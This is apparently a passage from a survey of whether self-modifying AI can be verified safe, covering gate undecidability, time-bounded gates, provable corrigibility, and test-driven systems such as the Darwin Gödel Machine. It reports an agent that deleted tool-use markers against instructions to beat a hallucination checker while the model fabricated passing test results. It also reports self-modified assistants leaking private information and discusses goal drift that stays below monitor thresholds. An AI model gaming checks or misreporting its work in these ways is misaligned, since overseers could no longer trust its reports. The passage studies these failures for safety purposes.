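These theorems show that every gate gives the wrong answer for some program. They don't imply that nobody can verify that a general AI is safe, because the program can depend on the gate. No single program makes every gate wrong, since for any given program, either the gate that always answers yes or the gate that always answers no is correct. Neither of those gates is informative, but a proof about the program would be. Moser and colleagues describe their theorems as worst-case results that leave room for useful gates in restricted settings.

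Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already answered this objection in 2013. Designers can choose to build only programs they understand, so they don't have to be able to judge any given program. A self-modifying agent can choose its successors in the same way. Compilers rely on a similar restriction. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) notes that they use type systems and other cautious forms of analysis. A type system rejects every program in which it can't rule out certain errors, including some correct programs, and programmers learn to write programs it accepts.

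Jacob Steinhardt, who had suggested martingales, described another method in a LessWrong discussion, *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*. For the dam, the designers would divide the possible water levels into a finite number of bands. For each band, they would list every band the water could reach in the next hour under the new program, though the list might also include some it could never reach. A computer could then check whether any path through the bands leads above the line. This check always finishes and covers every possible series of sensor readings, but it may reject a safe program because of a path that could never occur.

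Fallenstein agreed in the same discussion that the halting problem does not make program analysis impossible, and added that work on the Löbian obstacle had never been an attempt to get around undecidability. Choosing candidates carefully does not remove the Löbian obstacle if a parent still has to rely on what its successors will prove.

A system limited to understandable rewrites can still solve a wide range of problems. Many different programs behave the same way, so a gate that rejects one may accept another that does the same job. One objection to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff is that such a system is no longer general, because it gives up some possible improvements, but this treats "general" as meaning "free to become any program".

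The restriction could still make systems less capable. Developers train neural networks rather than writing them as code that is easy to analyze. If the systems they could verify were much less capable than the ones they could train, they would have a strong incentive to train systems they couldn't verify. Undecidability theorems don't determine how large that difference in capability would be.

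## Guarantees within a time limit

The theorems about gates allow programs to run for any length of time and use any amount of memory, but real computers have limits on both. In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, Hibbard (2014) argued that an agent in a finite universe can therefore do without Peano arithmetic and avoid the Löbian obstacle.

### Reasoning in a finite universe

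According to current physics, the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits of information, so an environment within it has a finite number of possible states. Hibbard also assumes that histories have a maximum length and that probabilities and utilities come from a finite set of numbers, so there are only finitely many possible agents, environments, goals and histories. A program can then check a statement such as "every successor keeps the water below the line" case by case. The resulting theory is consistent, and it proves or refutes every sentence in its language. Gödel's and Löb's theorems don't apply to it because it doesn't include arithmetic on numbers of unlimited size.

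The halting problem also becomes decidable when memory is limited. A program with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states. If it receives no new input and runs for more than 2ᴹ steps, it must have been in some state twice, so it will repeat the same steps forever.

However, a memory of only 400 bits has more than 10¹²⁰ possible states, too many for any computer in the universe to store even one bit about each. An agent would need short arguments that cover many cases, much as it needs a way to trust a child's proofs without listing every possible proof. Hibbard's argument shows that no theorem prevents the agent from having a complete theory, but it doesn't give the agent a practical way to use one. Hibbard expects inaccurate models of the environment and limits on memory and speed to cause more serious problems than logic does.

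Hibbard's own agent judges changes to itself from experience. For each past action, it calculates the discounted utility that followed, then searches for a program that predicts both its observations and these values. It chooses the action with the highest predicted value. This lets it evaluate getting a faster processor without simulating what it would do with one. Similarly, a chess program's rating rises predictably with the depth of its search, so programmers can estimate the strength of an improved version before they build it. Such estimates don't prove anything about a successor that differs from all earlier ones.

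### Machines that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no program can check every possible AI and propose building only AIs that are certain to stop. A neural network with a fixed number of layers is certain to stop, because it does a fixed amount of calculation for each input. If the input has L bits, the designers could run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and have another program, the *judge*, approve or reject each output.

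Melo and colleagues call this check "decidable, though intractable". A network that reads 20 water gauges, with 16 bits for each, has about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible inputs. It takes much less computation to run the judge on each output as it appears and replace any rejected output with one that the judge accepts. This works for any program that stops, but it requires a judge that correctly expresses what people want, and Melo and colleagues consider writing one the main difficulty.

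An agent runs its network repeatedly, and this could go on forever even if each run stops. Even if the judge approves each output, the whole series may not be acceptable. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest a limit of around 2⁸⁰ steps and about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to examine each one. A computer taking a billion steps a second would need 38 million years to reach that limit.

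They also suggest a utility function that subtracts a time penalty, which grows until it exceeds any possible reward. This gives the agent a reason to stop, in addition to the counter that forces it to stop.

Melo and colleagues expect guaranteed stopping to make an AI's other properties decidable, but this also requires a limit on the number of inputs. For example, the dam program that starts each hour k by running another program P for k steps always stops, but no checker can decide for every P whether the dam program is always safe. If a counter shuts the dam program down after 10,000 hours, the designers can check it by running it for each of those hours. With a self-modifying agent, the counter would have to cover the whole chain of successors, and no successor could be allowed to reset it.

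Melo and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that always stops may still be misaligned. Their proposal makes it possible to check whether the AI is aligned, but doesn't guarantee that it is.

### One finite machine or all of them

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that checking one finite machine isn't enough, because a self-modifying system may turn into a different one. Gumbau Mezquita wants a guarantee that covers every finite configuration the system might adopt, but argues that a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 makes such a guarantee impossible.

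Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. A *structure* is a collection of objects with relations between them, such as memory cells and the relation "comes right after". First-order sentences can refer to all or some of the objects in a structure but not to arbitrary sets of them.

The proof relies on the halting problem. For any program P, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run of P, with a correct start, each state following from the one before, and a stop at the end. If P stops, the whole run fits into some finite structure, and the sentence is true there. If P never stops, the sentence is false in every finite structure, so its negation is true in all of them. A program that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would eventually list this negation for every P that never stops.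 Running that program alongside P would therefore determine whether P stops, and Turing showed that no program can do this for every P.

| What the checker must cover | Can a program decide it? |
|---|---|
| One machine with a fixed amount of memory | Yes, though it may take far too long |
| All machines up to a fixed size | Yes, though it may take even longer |
| All finite machines, with no limit on size | No |

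Checking even one machine can be too hard. Gumbau Mezquita shows that for some safety requirements the problem is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. No known method solves such problems in polynomial time. A finite check can still be too long to finish, just as chess has about 10⁴⁴ positions, more than any computer can examine.

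Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that Melo and colleagues' exhaustive check can't cover every finite machine, but it doesn't show that their proposal fails, because they want to build particular machines with fixed limits. The theorem also assumes there is no largest machine, whereas Hibbard's limit on the size of the universe leaves only finitely many machines. And a proof about one program can cover computers of every size. For example, if the dam's operating manual is safe, a program that just follows it is safe on any machine that runs it correctly. The reply is strongest against designers who let a system grow without limit and expect an automatic checker to handle whatever it becomes.

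Designers can also limit how far ahead the agent plans. With three possible gate settings each hour, a dam program that plans one day ahead has about 280 billion plans to compare, a large but finite number. Gumbau Mezquita points out that such a limit makes the agent ignore later consequences. The dam program might keep the reservoir full today even though a flood is due the day after tomorrow.

### A gate with a time limit

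Moser and colleagues prove that a gate can be both sound and complete if it judges only what happens within fixed limits. They give a program a *bounded score* of 1 if it outputs 1 within T steps when run on the input 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. The gate considers up to B proposals:

```
measure the bounded score of the current program
for each of the first B proposals:
    wait up to a fixed number of steps for the proposal
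    if it arrives, run it for up to T steps
    if its bounded score is higher, accept it and stop
report "no improvement"
```

This procedure always finishes. It accepts only programs with a higher bounded score, and it accepts one if all B proposals arrive in time and include at least one such program.

Under a time limit, a program can no longer defeat the gate by running it on itself and doing the opposite of what the verdict calls for. Suppose such a program, q, is the only proposal and finishes in n steps, where n is at most the time limit T. The gate inside q would have to run q to its end, which takes at least n steps, and q would then need more steps to act on the verdict. So q would take more than n steps, a contradiction. This means q runs out of time and scores 0, and the gate is right to reject it.

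Predicting the verdict faster would not help q evade the gate either. The gate observes everything q does in its first T steps, so its verdict on the bounded score is correct whatever method q uses.

The gate can calculate a higher limit for a larger program, as long as it sets the limit before testing the program.

Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that interact with an environment. They assume a fixed number of rounds, a time limit for each decision, and finite lists of actions and observations. They also assume that a program can calculate the probabilities and rewards exactly as fractions. The expected reward is then a finite sum, though it can have very many terms. With ten possible water levels and 24 hourly rounds, there are up to 10²⁴ different series of readings.

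Without exact fractions, it may be impossible to decide which of two agents is better, because a program can approximate two numbers more and more closely without ever finding out whether they are equal. In that case, the gate could accept only updates that are better by at least a certain margin.

### Updates that lower the true score

Passing a bounded test at every update does not protect the goal over a series of updates. Moser and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that must output 1 on each of several tasks. The *measured score* counts the correct answers that arrive within T steps, and the *true score* counts all correct answers, however long they take. With six tasks, three updates have this effect:

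| Version | Fast and correct | Slow but correct | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After one update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After two updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one slow answer and replaces another with a wrong one. The measured score rises from 0 to 3, so the gate accepts all three updates, but the true score falls from 6 to 3. None of the programs refers to itself or to the gate.

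Whether this counts as a loss depends on the goal. If the dam program must set the gates before the water arrives, a late answer is useless, and the measured score may be the better one. The example shows a risk of tests whose time limit is shorter than the time the program would have in use.

With a longer limit, the gate would have measured scores of 6, 5, 4 and 3 and rejected all three updates. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend using a short limit for routine checks and occasionally repeating the tests with a longer one. The repeat tests have to include earlier versions, because a score of 3 for the latest version alone would look like the result of steady progress. It is unknown how fast the true score could fall if the source of the proposals adapted to the testing schedule.

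Gumbau Mezquita gives a similar example in which the tests expand over time. Suppose the designers test version t of the dam program on every hour from 0 to t. Version t could be safe for exactly those hours and unsafe after that. Every version would then pass all its tests despite being unsafe.

Testing also takes time. If a new version starts work before the gate has finished, it acts without approval. The designers can avoid this by leaving the old version in charge until the new one passes.

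### Staying correctable for a limited time

An agent is *corrigible* if people can still correct it, modify it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) studies an assistant that interacts with a person for a limited number of rounds. In each round, the assistant can act, ask for approval or shut itself off. It maximizes a weighted sum of five utilities, listed from most to least important: deferring to the person, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for violating the safety utilities.

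Nayebi requires every agent that the assistant creates to have the same five utilities. The theorem therefore assumes that successors inherit the goal, and asks how likely the assistant is to break its rules when it has learned the utilities imperfectly and plans imperfectly. Over T rounds, the chance of a violation is at most

> ε · C · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹).

Here ε combines the errors in learning and planning, C depends on the gaps between the weights, and γ is the discount factor, so a reward in the next round counts γ times as much as one now.

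The theorem's conditions can be met only if γ is less than 1/9. Nayebi defines three safety margins from the weights and requires each to be greater than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight scaled by its largest possible utility. One margin is never greater than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1. With γ below 1/9, each extra round multiplies the bound by more than nine, and the bound for ten rounds is over 400 million times the bound for one. The actual chance of a violation may be far smaller, but the theorem gives a useful guarantee only for a few rounds or for extremely small errors.

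Nayebi also considers an agent whose values an attacker has overwritten. No program can decide, for every such agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Nayebi therefore limits the question to the next H steps and calls an agent safe if it has exactly zero probability of violating corrigibility in that time. The check follows the agent together with its environment, so it also covers successors that take over within the H steps.

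According to Nayebi, a randomized program can carry out this check in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and log(1/δ), where n is the length of the description of the agent and its environment, and ε and δ set how well the check protects private data. (This ε is unrelated to the one in the bound above.) H must also be at most polynomial in these quantities. The agent's owner could also prove the result to others while revealing only whether the agent is safe.

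Taken literally, this result would settle a famous open problem. Suppose an agent picks random true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula and disables its off-switch only if those values make the formula true. Its probability of a violation is zero exactly when no values make the formula true, so a fast check would solve the *satisfiability problem*. Most researchers believe that no fast method for this problem exists, randomized or not.

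A weaker guarantee is easy to get by testing. If about 3,000 independent runs of H steps produce no violation, the designers can be 95% confident that the chance of a violation per run is below one in a thousand. Showing that it is below one in a billion, at the same confidence, would take about three billion runs without a violation. Neither result covers anything after step H, so the designers would have to repeat the tests as the agent changed.

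### Tests in place of proofs

Some self-modifying systems rely on tests alone. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) drop the original Gödel machine's proof requirement because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, a new tool might help or confuse a coding agent, depending on how its language model was trained.

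The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code that lets it run commands and edit files. The model never changes, but the agent can rewrite the code. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few children.
2. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
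3. The system tests the resulting child on programming tasks.
4. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The last step matters because a change that lowers the score can lead to a better agent later. In one run, the best agent's ancestry included two such changes. The agents can't modify the archive or the rule for picking parents, whereas the original Gödel machine could rewrite even its requirement for proof.

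Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, on a subset of the tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
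| SWE-bench, with the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The last two rows suggest that the agents learned more than how to pass one test. The improvements included editing single lines instead of whole files, and making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. Scores also rose when the researchers replaced the language model with others. Versions without the archive, or with a fixed agent making all the changes, did worse. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

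*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) rates an agent by the benchmark results of its descendants, because an agent that scores well may not produce good successors. Suppose one agent solves 40% of the tasks and its descendants average 35%, while another solves 30% and its descendants average 45%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favor the second for further development. It has to estimate the descendants' performance from those tested so far.

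Schmidhuber, who designed the original Gödel machine, and his co-authors prove that a system that knew the true value of this measure could do what the original machine does, under assumptions that *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes as reasonable. But unlike the original machine's proof, an average over descendants can't rule out that one of them will be harmful.

On SWE-bench and Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine produced better agents than earlier self-improving systems and took less time. Wang and colleagues also found that its best SWE-bench agent beat SWE-agent, a leading human-designed system, on another set of tasks, SWE-bench Lite, when both used the same language model. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) gives Hyperagents and Gödel Agent as examples of systems that go further and let agents edit the procedure that produces the modifications.

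### Testing whether the goal survives

These benchmark scores count solved programming tasks, not whether a successor has kept its goal. An agent could solve more tasks while becoming less honest or less careful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call benchmark gains "necessary but insufficient" and warn that repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment if the tests leave out important properties. They found no evidence of harmful behavior in their agents, which ran in isolated environments with time limits.

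The researchers did see an agent cheat on a test. Their language model sometimes wrote fake output from tools it had not used, such as a report that all tests had passed. They ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 rounds to reduce this behavior. The software printed special markers whenever the agent really used a tool, and a hidden checking program looked for copies of these markers in the model's own text. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The checker then found no copies, but the model could still invent tool results. Another agent reduced the problem without cheating and scored 1.67, so a gate based only on the score would have favored the agent that cheated.

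Other researchers have tested the safety of self-evolving agents directly. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), one study found that these agents became less safe through changes to the model, accumulated memories, faulty tools and altered workflows. For example, models that trained themselves refused fewer unsafe requests. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) object that the study compared overall safety before and after the changes but did not show that self-modification caused particular failures.

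The tests compare each self-modifying agent with a twin that can't modify itself. Both are personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each of the 48 test sequences starts with five ordinary tasks, during which the self-modifying agent may rewrite its instructions, its handling of memory or its tools. Five safety tests follow, with self-modification switched off. In one example, an agent adopts a rule in response to feedback, and the rule helps with the current task. The agent later applies the rule where it doesn't belong and gives somebody access information they don't need, which its twin keeps private.

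Das and colleagues used three recent language models and three kinds of self-modification. The self-modifying agents completed more tasks than their twins in all but one comparison. In every comparison, they also had safety failures that the researchers traced to earlier modifications, while the twins had none. However, the researchers had repeatedly revised the tasks to find ones where the modified agent failed and its twin did not. The results show that useful changes can cause later failures, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Language models also judged which behavior was unsafe and what had caused it.

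The agents' written reasoning also differed from their twins', and monitoring it could reduce unsafe behavior with few false alarms. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a more general monitor that measures how far the meaning and statistics of a system's answers drift over repeated cycles of self-improvement. Its alarm thresholds are based on the drift measured during a calibration phase. A dam program that no longer aimed to prevent floods but behaved normally in everyday weather could stay below every threshold until the first flood.
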